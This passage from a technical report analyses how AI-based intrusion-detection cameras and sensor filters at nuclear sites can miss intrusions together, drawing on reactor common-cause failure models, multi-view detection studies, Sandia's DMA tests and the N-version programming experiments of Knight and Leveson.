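After k cameras have missed, the chance that the next one also misses is (a + k)/(a + b + k). For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, a is 0.4 and a + b is 4, so the chances for three cameras are 0.4/4 = 0.1, 1.4/5 = 0.28 and 2.4/6 = 0.4. Multiplying them gives a 0.0112 chance that all three miss, about 11 times the 0.001 chance if misses were independent. For ρ = 0.5, the chances are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.7, and their product is 0.0385, almost 39 times the independent figure.

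Under this distribution, adding cameras lowers the chance that they all miss, but slowly. At ρ = 0.2, it takes eight cameras to get that chance below 0.001, the figure for three independent cameras. At ρ = 0.5, 1.3% of intrusions still get past all ten cameras in a ten-camera system, more than would get past two independent cameras.

A learned detector might instead have a blind spot, some kind of scenario in which it fails whatever the view. Suppose this happens in 5% of scenarios. To keep p at 0.1, each camera must miss about 5.3% of intrusions in the other scenarios, where the cameras are independent. All three then miss with probability

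0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

Almost all of this probability comes from the blind spot. Adding cameras beyond the third would leave it at 0.050, because they reduce only the other term, which is already about 0.0001.

The correlation in the blind-spot case is about 0.47, slightly less than the 0.5 that gave 0.0385 under the beta distribution. So the cameras with the lower correlation have the higher joint miss probability. The reason is visible in the formula for three cameras:

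E[θ³] = p³ + 3p Var(θ) + E[(θ − p)³]

Knowing p and ρ determines the first two terms but not the last, which is large when a few scenarios are very much harder than the rest. Three different patterns of difficulty, all with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.47, give these results:

| Pattern of difficulty | Three cameras all miss | Ten cameras all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each camera misses 53% in 19% of scenarios and nothing in the rest | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
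| Beta distribution | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Every camera misses in 5% of scenarios, each misses 5.3% in the rest | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Testing only pairs of cameras cannot distinguish these three patterns, because any two cameras would miss together on 5.3% of intrusions in all of them. For three cameras, the top and bottom rows are also the extremes that this model allows at p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.47, so the analyst is wrong by less than a factor of two. For ten cameras, those rows differ by more than a hundredfold. Eckhardt and Lee questioned whether the single correlation factor in an earlier model could capture how the chance of joint failure varies from input to input.

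The chance of a system miss also depends on how alarms are combined. Eckhardt and Lee studied programs that take a majority vote, and a site might similarly require alarms from two cameras out of three to reduce nuisance alarms. The system then misses whenever at least two cameras miss, with probability E[3θ² − 2θ³]. This is 0.028 for independent cameras and 0.062 under the beta distribution with ρ = 0.2. Correlation therefore roughly doubles the probability, whereas it multiplied the chance of three misses by eleven, but the probability under voting was much higher to begin with. When any one alarm is enough, adding a camera can never raise the chance of a system miss, but under majority voting it can. In scenarios where each camera is more likely to miss than to detect, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely, and Eckhardt and Lee give cases in which a voting group does worse than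 a single program.

### Shortcuts from reactor risk assessment

Reactor analysts met the same problem with pumps, valves and generators, and they usually avoid modelling difficulty at all. The beta-factor model divides each component's failure probability into two parts. A share β belongs to causes that fail the whole group together, and the rest belongs to causes that strike components independently. For n cameras this gives approximately

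P(all n miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09³, or about 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0107. Even though nine-tenths of each camera's misses are independent of the other cameras, the joint miss probability is more than ten times the 0.001 it would be if all misses were independent. Adding more cameras can never bring this probability below βp. The blind-spot example closely matches this model with β = 0.5, because half of each camera's misses come from the blind spot.

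Littlewood cites a 1981 report for the UK Atomic Energy Authority in which Bourne, Edwards and colleagues claimed to have some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. For the three cameras, those values would give joint miss probabilities from 0.008 to 0.040. But the data came from hardware, and choosing β for a learned detector is a separate problem.

Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve, though he found little hard evidence on how it behaves in practice. Efforts to improve each component may remove its individual faults and leave the shared ones. Suppose a developer retrains the detector in the blind-spot example and cuts the ordinary misses from 5% to 1% without changing the blind spot. Each camera now misses 6% of intrusions instead of 10%. An analyst who kept β at 0.5 would calculate a joint miss probability of 0.030. The actual probability is still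 0.050 because the blind spot remains, so β has risen to 0.83. The example suggests that an analyst should not reuse β for a new version of a detector without new tests.

The beta-factor model is all or nothing, with no shared cause that affects two cameras out of three. The alpha-factor model fills that gap, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe it as one of the two models that predominate in risk assessments of commercial reactors. For a group of m components, α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail through the same cause:

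α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

where n_k is the number of such events. Suppose the records for three cameras contain 100 events with at least one miss. One camera missed in 80 of them, two missed in 10, and all three missed in 10, so the alpha factors are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The events contain 80 + 20 + 30 = 130 individual misses, or about 43 per camera. Since each camera misses a tenth of all intrusions, there must have been about 433 intrusions, and all three cameras missed 10 of them. Leaving aside coincidences between separate causes, the joint miss probability is 0.023.

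Real values for reactor equipment are much lower. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α_2 of 0.0107 in a group of two, so about 11 in 1,000 failure events disable both pumps. The share is about three times as high, 0.0347, among events with an environmental cause.

These numbers come from decades of plant records. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how analysts search failure reports from US plants for events in which several similar components failed, then record them in a database. Many events are ambiguous. One pump may have failed while another was only degraded, or the failures may have happened some time apart. The analysts therefore weight each event by how badly the components had degraded, how close together in time they failed and how likely it is that they shared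 a cause. They also convert events from groups of one size to groups of another. Most types of component have too few events of their own, so the analysts finally combine the counts with a prior distribution, a starting estimate based on records from the whole industry.

Several people check each classification, but Ma, Atwood and Schroeder acknowledge that classifying events remains a matter of engineering judgement. Data are also getting scarcer. US plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and only about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Fewer events are good news for safety, but they make the estimates depend more on the prior.

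Before using either model, the analyst must decide which components belong in a group. According to an NRC report, the components in such a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment and so have a high potential for shared failure, though uncertainties in the modelling can exaggerate that potential. By this description, cameras that share a detection model would belong in one group even if they stood on opposite sides of a site.

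Security analysts could use this method, but its numbers differ even between pumps and strainers, so there is little reason to expect them to suit cameras running a learned detector. In the 2026 figures, the starting estimates for strainers are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower. Plants also test pumps routinely and notice when one fails to start, but a camera that misses an intruder leaves no record of the miss, so analysts would have to get most of their counts from staged intrusions.

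### When the ranking reverses

Suppose three cameras guard one path before the critical detection point, each with a detection probability of 0.9. Two unlike sensors guard another path, with detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95. Suppose also that every alarm reaches the guards and leaves them enough time, so that P(I) is simply one minus the joint miss probability. If the unlike sensors are independent of each other, the two paths compare as follows:

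| Assumption about the three cameras | P(I), three cameras | P(I), two unlike sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Beta distribution, ρ = 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Beta distribution, ρ = 0.2 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Blind spot in 5% of scenarios | 0.950 | 0.995 |

At ρ = 0.2, an intruder would have a 0.0112 probability of getting through unnoticed on the camera path, more than twice the 0.005 on the path with two sensors. The two probabilities are equal at a correlation of only about 0.1. A program that multiplies miss probabilities would instead report the two-sensor path as the weaker one, and the site might buy a third sensor for that path.

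This comparison favors the unlike sensors because it assumes they miss independently, when they may share weaknesses too. If two sensors have miss probabilities p_A and p_B, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)). With miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, a correlation of about 0.095 would raise this probability from 0.005 to 0.0112, the same as for the three cameras at ρ = 0.2.

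## One model on many cameras: the same weaknesses seen from different views

Two cameras that share a model will not always miss the same intrusions, because a detector's output depends on its input as well as its weights. The model is a function f that gives a picture x the same score f(x) whichever camera took it. But two cameras take different pictures of the same person, x₁ and x₂, so f(x₁) may pass the alarm threshold when f(x₂) does not. How often both cameras miss the same person depends on what their pictures have in common.

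### What changes from camera to camera

Distance, angle, background and glare differ between views. One camera may show an intruder from the side at 20 metres against pale gravel, and another from the front at 70 metres against a hedge. But the weather, the darkness and the intruder's build, clothing and way of moving are the same for every camera throughout the intrusion.

Suppose a detector would give a person a score of 0.9 in ideal conditions. Fog lowers the score by 0.2 at every camera, and the person's unfamiliar appearance lowers it by another 0.15, which leaves 0.55. Camera 1's poor view takes off a further 0.1, while camera 2's good view takes off only 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, camera 1 misses the person at 0.45 and camera 2 detects them at 0.53. If the fog had lowered the score by 0.3 instead, the scores would have been 0.35 and 0.43, and both cameras would have missed the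 person. Real detectors don't combine these effects by simple subtraction, but the example shows how a second view can catch a person the first camera misses in light fog, yet miss them too in thicker fog.

If the effects of the views are unrelated to each other, all the correlation comes from the fixed conditions. They are the scenario s of the earlier calculation, and they set its difficulty, θ(s). How much they matter depends on their share of the variation in scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and each camera misses 10% of intrusions:

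| Share of score variance from fixed conditions | Both cameras miss | Miss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0 |
| One tenth | 1.3% | 0.04 |
| Half | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| Four fifths | 5.6% | 0.51 |

Two cameras running the same weights could have almost independent misses, but only if nearly all the variation in what they miss came from differences between their views. That seems unlikely at night or in fog.

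Research on vehicles that share laser scans has separated the effect of a vehicle's view from the difficulty of the object itself. In *C-MASS* (2024), one detection network processes scans of the same objects from two vehicles. The chance of a miss falls as more laser points land on the object, and the number of points depends on the vehicle's view. Each object's difficulty is defined as the logarithm of the number of points the network needs to detect it. Most objects are near the easy end, with a long tail of hard ones. The hardest objects need an unusually good view from at least one vehicle to be detected.

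Different views also did not remove the correlation in an experiment with toy images. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) gave neural networks up to five flat projections of the same three-dimensional handwritten digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more efficiently than the other methods tested, but the networks still performed worse than independent ones would, presumably because some digits are badly written from every side.

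Missed detections are also correlated across successive frames from one camera. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume independence when updates are frequent, because detections at nearby moments are highly correlated. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a person in half of all frames would miss ten frames in a row only about once in a thousand times. Correlation makes such runs more likely. A person who keeps walking eventually presents a new view, so a few seconds of video give a better chance of detection than one frame, though a much smaller chance than the number of frames suggests.

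Some multi-camera software nevertheless assumes independence. *A Bayesian Filter for Multi-view 3D Multi-object Tracking with Occlusion Handling* (2020) accounts for one object hiding another, but it treats each camera's detections as independent of the other cameras', given the objects. This assumption is weaker than full independence and may be good enough for tracking people through a well-lit room. In fog it would fail unless someone adjusted every camera's detection probability for the weather.

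### How much a second view helped in a driving simulator

There seems to be no published measurement of how often surveillance cameras that share a model miss the same intrusion. The closest evidence comes from a simulated car. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared two ways of adding variety to a detection system. One fed five camera views to one model, and the other fed one view to five different models. The paper calls each combination of a model and a view a version.

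The pictures came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that labels every object automatically. Five cameras at the front of the car each took 2,000 images during a drive. One was in the centre, and the others were 30 or 60 centimetres to either side. A small, fast detector called YOLOv8n processed all five views. For the comparison, YOLOv8n and four detectors of other designs processed the central view.

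Nagao and Machida count errors object by object. Older metrics count a whole image as wrong if the detector makes any mistake in it, which hides the cases where two versions fail on different objects. For each image, the new metrics take all the real objects together with anything that a version detected falsely:

Cov_OD = 1 − average share of objects that every version gets wrong

Cer_OD = 1 − average share of objects that at least one version gets wrong

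Cov_OD and Cer_OD stand for coverage and certainty in object detection. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both versions detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. Cov_OD is then 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3, whereas the older metrics would both be zero. Combining the versions' outputs can't do better than Cov_OD, because if every version gets an object wrong, there is no correct output to choose.

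The share of objects that every version got wrong is 1 − Cov_OD:

| Number of versions | One model, several views | One view, several models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding a second view removed a fifth of the errors. Using all five views removed half, the same as adding a second model.

The results also allow a rough comparison with what independent errors would produce. Cov_OD gives the overlap between two versions' errors, and Cer_OD gives the total area they cover, so together they imply an average error rate of about 19% per version. Independent errors would have overlapped on at most 3.8% of objects for the two views and 3.4% for the two models. The actual overlap was about four times as large for the views and three times as large for the models, which corresponds to correlations of roughly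 0.75 and 0.4.

Using a different model did not always help. Nagao and Machida added two more detectors and tried all 21 pairs. YOLOv8n with YOLOv5n, an older member of the same family, had a Cov_OD of 0.845, no better than YOLOv8n with a second camera 30 centimetres away. The best pair reached 0.929 and included SSD, the least accurate of the five original models, so a weak detector can still be useful in a pair if its errors fall on different objects.

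Extra views also reduced accuracy when Nagao and Machida accepted a detection from any of them. Five views lowered mAP, a standard score that both false detections and missed objects reduce, from 0.522 to 0.387. Accepting a detection from any of four models instead raised it to 0.588. A site that accepts an alarm from any camera would likewise have fewer misses but more nuisance alarms.

### From moving cars to fixed cameras

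The correlation between two well-separated cameras at a real site would probably be lower than 0.75. Cameras 30 centimetres apart have nearly the same angle, distance and background. Cameras on opposite sides of a yard would show different sides of the intruder, and one might have thicker fog between it and the intruder. Nagao and Machida also scored every view against the objects visible from the central camera, which puts the side cameras at a disadvantage.

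Other differences could make fixed cameras worse. A car's background keeps changing, so a stretch of road that confuses the detector is soon behind it, whereas a fixed camera keeps the same background for years. If the detector misses people in front of a hedge today, it will probably miss them there tomorrow, and the extra frames will do little to help it detect an intruder crossing that spot. Simulated road users also probably look more ordinary than an intruder.

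The study's percentages also combine false detections with missed objects, so they are not rates of joint misses. They count objects in single images, and many of these are presumably the same cars a moment later. An analyst needs the share of whole intrusions during which no camera raised an alarm, so these percentages should not go into a path calculation. The analyst can still use the study's counting method and its tentative ranking, in which a different kind of model helped more than a slightly different view.

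### What one error can remove

A site can run the software in a small computer at each camera, on a central server that processes all the video, or as an alarm filter behind sensors of different kinds. Each arrangement has a different worst case:

| Arrangement | A computer fails or has a wrong setting | The model has a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at each camera | One camera stops detecting | Every camera with a hard enough view misses |
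| Central server | All cameras stop detecting | Every camera with a hard enough view misses |
| One filter behind unlike sensors | All alarms may stop | The filter can reject an intrusion that several sensors detected |

Moving the model from the cameras to a server does not change f, so misses caused by the weights stay the same. The server adds equipment faults that affect easy intrusions as well as hard ones. It can also combine evidence from several cameras before deciding. Scores of 0.45 and 0.43 from two cameras are each below the threshold, but together they might justify an alarm.

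Equipment faults are easier to notice than intrusions that a filter wrongly rejects. A server that stops sending signals can trigger a warning, but the filter's error produces none. Horowitz asks whether the loss of a sensor could count as a detection. If it did, he notes, operators would still have to locate the intruder, and he lists redundant assessment among the concerns.

The filter is what engineers call a series element, a part that every signal must pass through. Write J for the joint miss probability of the sensors and q for the chance that the filter rejects a real intrusion after at least one sensor has alarmed. The chance that the system misses is then

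J + (1 − J) × q

If three sensors of different kinds miss independently, each with probability 0.1, J is 0.001. If the filter rejects 2% of real intrusions, the system misses 2.1% of intrusions, 21 times as many as the sensors alone would miss. A fourth such sensor would lower J to 0.0001, but the system would still miss 2.0%. As with a shared radio link, extra sensors cannot bring the miss rate below the filter's 2% unless they also help the filter decide correctly.

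A path-analysis program won't show this limit if the filter's performance is included in each sensor's detection probability. Each sensor's detection probability is then 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, and the calculated probability that all three miss is 0.118³, or 0.0016. If the filter makes only one decision about the whole incident, the correct probability is 0.021, almost 13 times as high.

A site may still be safer with the filter than without it. Suppose nuisance alarms are so frequent that operators dismiss 10% of real intrusions. Operators are a series element too, so the site misses about 10% even with excellent sensors. If the filter removes enough nuisance alarms to cut the operators' error rate to 1%, the site misses about 3%, even though the filter rejects 2% of real intrusions. The case for a filter is therefore weaker at sites where operators were already coping well with nuisance alarms.

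Software that combines data from several sensors can discard a correct reading. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a case in Openpilot, a driver-assistance program that combines camera and radar data. Both sensors correctly located the car ahead, but Openpilot ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera model's confidence was below 50%, and in this case it was 49.9%. The car hit the one in front, although using the radar data would have avoided the collision.

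Combining sensors can also conceal the loss of one. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) states that methods that compensate for a degraded sensor do not inherently identify which sensor is faulty. Operators of a site with a similar system might believe they had three working sensors when the system was relying on two.

### Sandia's neural network

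The alarm filter that Galiardi and colleagues proposed is a series element with some internal redundancy. Two smaller networks, a long short-term memory and a liquid state machine, classify each clip, and the system averages their outputs. But both take their input from the same pretrained image network. If that network's output does not distinguish a crouching person from a bush, neither smaller network can tell them apart.

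With the better image network, the two networks' best accuracies were 93.1% and 92.3%, so they were wrong on 6.9% and 7.7% of clips. Galiardi and colleagues do not report how often both were wrong on the same clip. That would be 0.5% of clips if the errors were independent and 6.9% if they overlapped completely. The combined system's accuracy does not help narrow this down, because in all seven configurations it is exactly the average of the two networks' accuracies. A real vote would be unlikely to produce that seven times, so the combined figures may have been calculated as averages rather than measured. They give no evidence that one network made up for the other's mistakes.

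Galiardi and colleagues also cut each video into many short clips by sliding a window along it. A single hard-to-detect person could therefore account for many of the clips the networks got wrong, so the number of clips is a poor measure of how many separate intrusions the networks faced.

### Deliberate Motion Analytics

Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), Sandia's other filter, uses more varied sensors. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) describes a version that combines radar, laser scanners and thermal cameras with video analytics. This helps because a camera facing the sun may miss an intruder whom radar would detect. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) explains that DMA keeps several possible explanations of the readings and postpones uncertain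 decisions until it has more data. In one 15-hour recording, it reduced a large number of radar alarms to two, both caused by people crossing the zone.

DMA also sometimes raises an alarm when a single sensor does and sometimes only when several sensors agree, so its miss rate is hard to calculate from the sensors' own miss rates. To go undetected, an intruder must evade every sensor in the first case but only one of the required sensors in the second. Either way, the final alarm depends on a single algorithm. Horowitz notes that NRC guidance calls for perimeter segments that alarm independently, whereas Sandia has developed DMA to cover a full circle, and he expects this difference to affect whether the NRC accepts it.

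DMA has performed well in tests so far. In the trial outside the fence line that Russell reported in 2026, it missed none of 140 staged intrusions, which supports an average sensing probability of about 98% at 95% confidence across the four kinds of movement. Russell's 2021 slides, *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*, report the same test results with more detail on nuisance alarms. In 28 hours the radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms, the video analytics produced 143,211, and DMA produced none. The video count was partly due to a suspected faulty camera or unstable tower. Russell rightly called it premature to state a nuisance alarm rate for DMA, because zero alarms in 28 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.6 a day, above the NRC's recommended limit of one per zone per day.

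Sandia then built a test area to simulate a small modular reactor and ran more than 576 staged intrusions there, including 408 that crossed the perimeter at right angles, 120 at corners and 48 on a diagonal. Russell reported in his 2026 slides that both detection and nuisance alarms were better than the Department of Energy requires. In his 2023 slides, he put the radar's nuisance alarms at about 10 million in 60 days. He estimated that DMA had none from wind and rain. In an earlier 24-day test of a single zone, DMA produced 20 nuisance alarms, or about 0.8 a day, all from wildlife.

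DMA cannot make up for data its sensors don't supply. *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) describes a pilot in which the system did not meet the detection requirement for one kind of movement and needed a faster sensor.

None of these reports gives the joint misses of radar and video. The published totals do not separate DMA detections in which both sensors picked up the intruder from those in which only one did. If the video analytics missed 30 of the 140 intrusions and radar caught them all, the totals would be the same as if neither sensor had missed any.

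A set of drone tests in Russell's 2026 slides comes closer. Over 95 flights, Sandia measured the detection rates of three radars, first alone and then combined through DMA with a receiver that listens for radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25%:

| Radar | Alone | Combined with the receiver | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 42% |
| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 66% |
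| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 85% |

The combined results match what independent sensors would produce, within the error expected from so few flights. If DMA wrongly rejected some of the drones, the sensors themselves must have performed even better than these results show. The results are encouraging for pairing sensors that respond to different physical signals, but they are weak evidence about two cameras with the same detector, or about radar and video watching a person on the ground.

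In 2024 the NRC asked for an assessment of DMA's vulnerabilities, and Sandia scheduled it for the 2026 budget year. Russell's 2025 plan begins with a functional check, in which three kinds of target cross at 11 positions. Specialists from Sandia and other agencies then look for weaknesses. For each weakness, analysts are to determine whether the sensors or the algorithm failed, which would show how much of DMA's miss rate comes from J and how much from q. Russell's 2026 slides listed a completion date of June 2026. But Sandia expected to restrict the report and possibly classify part of it, so this breakdown of the miss rate may never become public.

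## What the N-version programming experiments found

Software engineers have been counting joint failures in computer programs since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same specification. The programs, called versions, run side by side on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The method works best if the programmers make unrelated mistakes, because a majority of the versions will then very rarely be wrong at once.

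By the mid-1980s, engineers were already relying on separately written programs to fail independently. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two such programs, and researchers had proposed the same approach for shutting down nuclear reactors. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mentions a suggestion that developers could buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. The paper describes an experiment that tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

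### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to program a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, though they could consult any reference book. Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

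Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs, which Knight and Leveson compare to about 20 years of operation. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false values differed from the output of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests.

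Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. That statistic, z = 100.51, means the actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher than independence predicts. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

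Bad habits learned at the same university explain little of the overlap in failures. According to the paper's tables, an average pair of programs from the same university failed together on 15 inputs, compared with 11 for an average pair from different universities.

### What a second or third program was worth

Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on 936, including all 323 that defeated version 8. Version 20 would therefore have added nothing as a backup for version 8. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an expected 0.3 joint failures per million inputs, about a thousandth of the actual number. A backup can be useless even when the correlation between failures is well below 1. Here it was only about 0.59, because version 20 also failed on many inputs that version 8 handled correctly.

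Other pairs did much better. Version 24 failed 260 times but never together with a program from Virginia. Of the 90 pairs from different universities in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common. The dependence was concentrated in some groups of programs, and an assessor could not have used the programmers' universities or experience to tell which groups to avoid.

Knight and Leveson also report how many programs failed on each input, which is enough to calculate how well every possible pair or trio would have done on average:

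| Programs | The system fails if | Failures per million inputs | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | it fails | 702 | 702 |
| Two | both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three | at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |
| Three | all three fail | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Majority voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but the reduction would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. The last row, where the system fails only if all three programs fail, is closer to a site where an alarm from any one camera is enough. All three programs failed together much less often than two out of three did, but still about 7,000 times as often as they would have if failures were independent, compared with 34 times for the majority vote.

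### Two mistakes that several people made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They describe two in detail.

In the first, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required a comparison of limited precision, and cosines can be nearly equal when the angles are not. For example, 2° is twice 1°, but the cosines of the two angles differ by less than 0.05%. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

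The second concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, then from any one of the points, the other two are either in the same direction (an angle of 0°) or in opposite directions (180°). More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code was different. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the other fail.

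The same misunderstanding can thus produce failures that overlap completely or hardly at all. Knight and Leveson later reported that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, could also make two programs fail on the same input. So an assessor can't tell from a list of faults how often programs will fail together, and needs to compare their results on the same inputs.

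Knight and Leveson offer two possible reasons why so many of the remaining faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, which is the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary testing may catch one person's careless slip more easily than a misconception many people share, so the faults that survive would be disproportionately shared.

### The objections

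Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly disputed the experiment. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis blamed the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson had not required a particular development method, and he thought a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They replied that all the university experiments had used students, including those at UCLA. Their programs also failed far less often than those in one earlier UCLA experiment, which averaged a 27% failure rate, although they conceded that its inputs may have been unusually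 hard. One of their participants, who had more than ten years of professional experience, wrote a program whose failures were correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests were used only to select programs for the experiment. They cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. People who write tests may share the programmers' misconceptions.

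Another complaint was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for variety. UCLA's own six-language experiment had used a 64-page one. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification left programmers fewer choices because it dictated algorithms and data structures, while theirs stated what the program had to do and let programmers choose how to do it.

The UCLA group had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before accepting its programs, and treated this as a conflicting result. But the group counted identical faults and did not publish a test of whether the programs failed together, so the two results are hard to compare.

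Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that most of the programs can be wrong without the voter selecting a wrong answer, because their wrong answers may differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no usable answer has still failed. Joseph's argument hardly applies to intrusion detection, because cameras that miss an intruder all produce the same result, no alarm, even if they miss the intruder for completely different reasons.

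Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument about whether these 27 programs failed independently. A stricter process might still have produced fewer shared faults, but neither side had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result applied to one small problem. They warned that reliability calculations based on independence might be far too optimistic, but they did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

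### Later experiments

A larger project soon gave a similar result. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) studied 20 programs by 60 programmers from four American universities. The programs estimated an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. Knight and Leveson report that the programs did not fail independently, although the developers had used a method closely related to UCLA's. The research team included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

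In 2002, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote programs for a corrected version of the same specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, reports how the programs performed on 100,000 random inputs after an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases. Thirty programs never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving two programs. One of the two was always the same badly written program, which contained hand-entered results for particular tests.

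These results look much more favourable to N-version programming, and in one respect they are better than Cai and colleagues say. Given how often each of the four programs failed, independence predicts about 63 coincident failures, slightly more than the 57 that occurred. But the totals are close partly because opposite departures from independence in individual pairs offset each other. One pair failed together 25 times, when independence predicts 8. Another pair never failed together, when independence predicts 17, because one of its programs failed only in exceptional operating states, where the other rarely failed. The experiment is also a weak test because only four programs ever failed.

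In another respect, Cai and colleagues are too optimistic. They divide the 57 coincidences by the 5,984 possible trios to calculate that a three-version system would be about 15,000 times as reliable as a single program. But each pair that failed together belongs to 32 trios, and would outvote the third program in all of them. Correcting this reduces the improvement to about 460-fold, which is still impressive. Their second estimate, of 900 to 20,000, uses the same division.

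Eleven of the American teams forgot to cut sensor readings to 12 bits, and four Hong Kong teams made the same mistake 17 years later. Shared faults were most common in the display module, one of the easiest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid too little attention to it. If so, difficulty alone does not explain why people make the same mistakes.

These experiments each cover one problem. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) studied how much the results vary between problems, using more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online competition with over 1,500 problems. He considered pairs in which only one program has to be correct, as with two cameras when either can raise the alarm. For reliable programs, a second version cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently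 of each other. Using a different programming language helped a little more, though the gain was small among C, C++ and Pascal. The programs were small, and van der Meulen had little control over who wrote them or how.

Evidence from commercial software is more limited. Ilir Gashi, whose work van der Meulen summarises, examined a sample of bug reports from four database products. Very few bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. This suggests that products from different companies can differ enough to be useful backups, though bug reports include only the failures that somebody noticed.

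### Several versions or one good one

Money spent on a second and third version could instead pay for improving the first. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) examines Les Hatton's argument that the extra versions are a better use of the money. Hatton accepts that versions tend to fail together, but argues that three ordinary versions with a vote will still be more reliable than one excellent version, and that the advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

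Hatton's argument depends on the gain from voting growing as the individual programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time, to roughly imitate a better development process. The gain fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after they removed four programs, then rose to 59-fold after they removed ten. Overall, these results support Hatton, although the later figures come from few programs and even fewer failures.

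The four-university data mostly showed the opposite. Littlewood and colleagues compared six operating conditions that differed in how many sensors had failed. In one condition, a single program failed on 0.6% of inputs, and voting reduced this 64-fold. In the condition where single programs did best, failing on 0.004% of inputs, voting halved the failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that dependence may rise or fall as programs improve, and that it is very hard to predict which.

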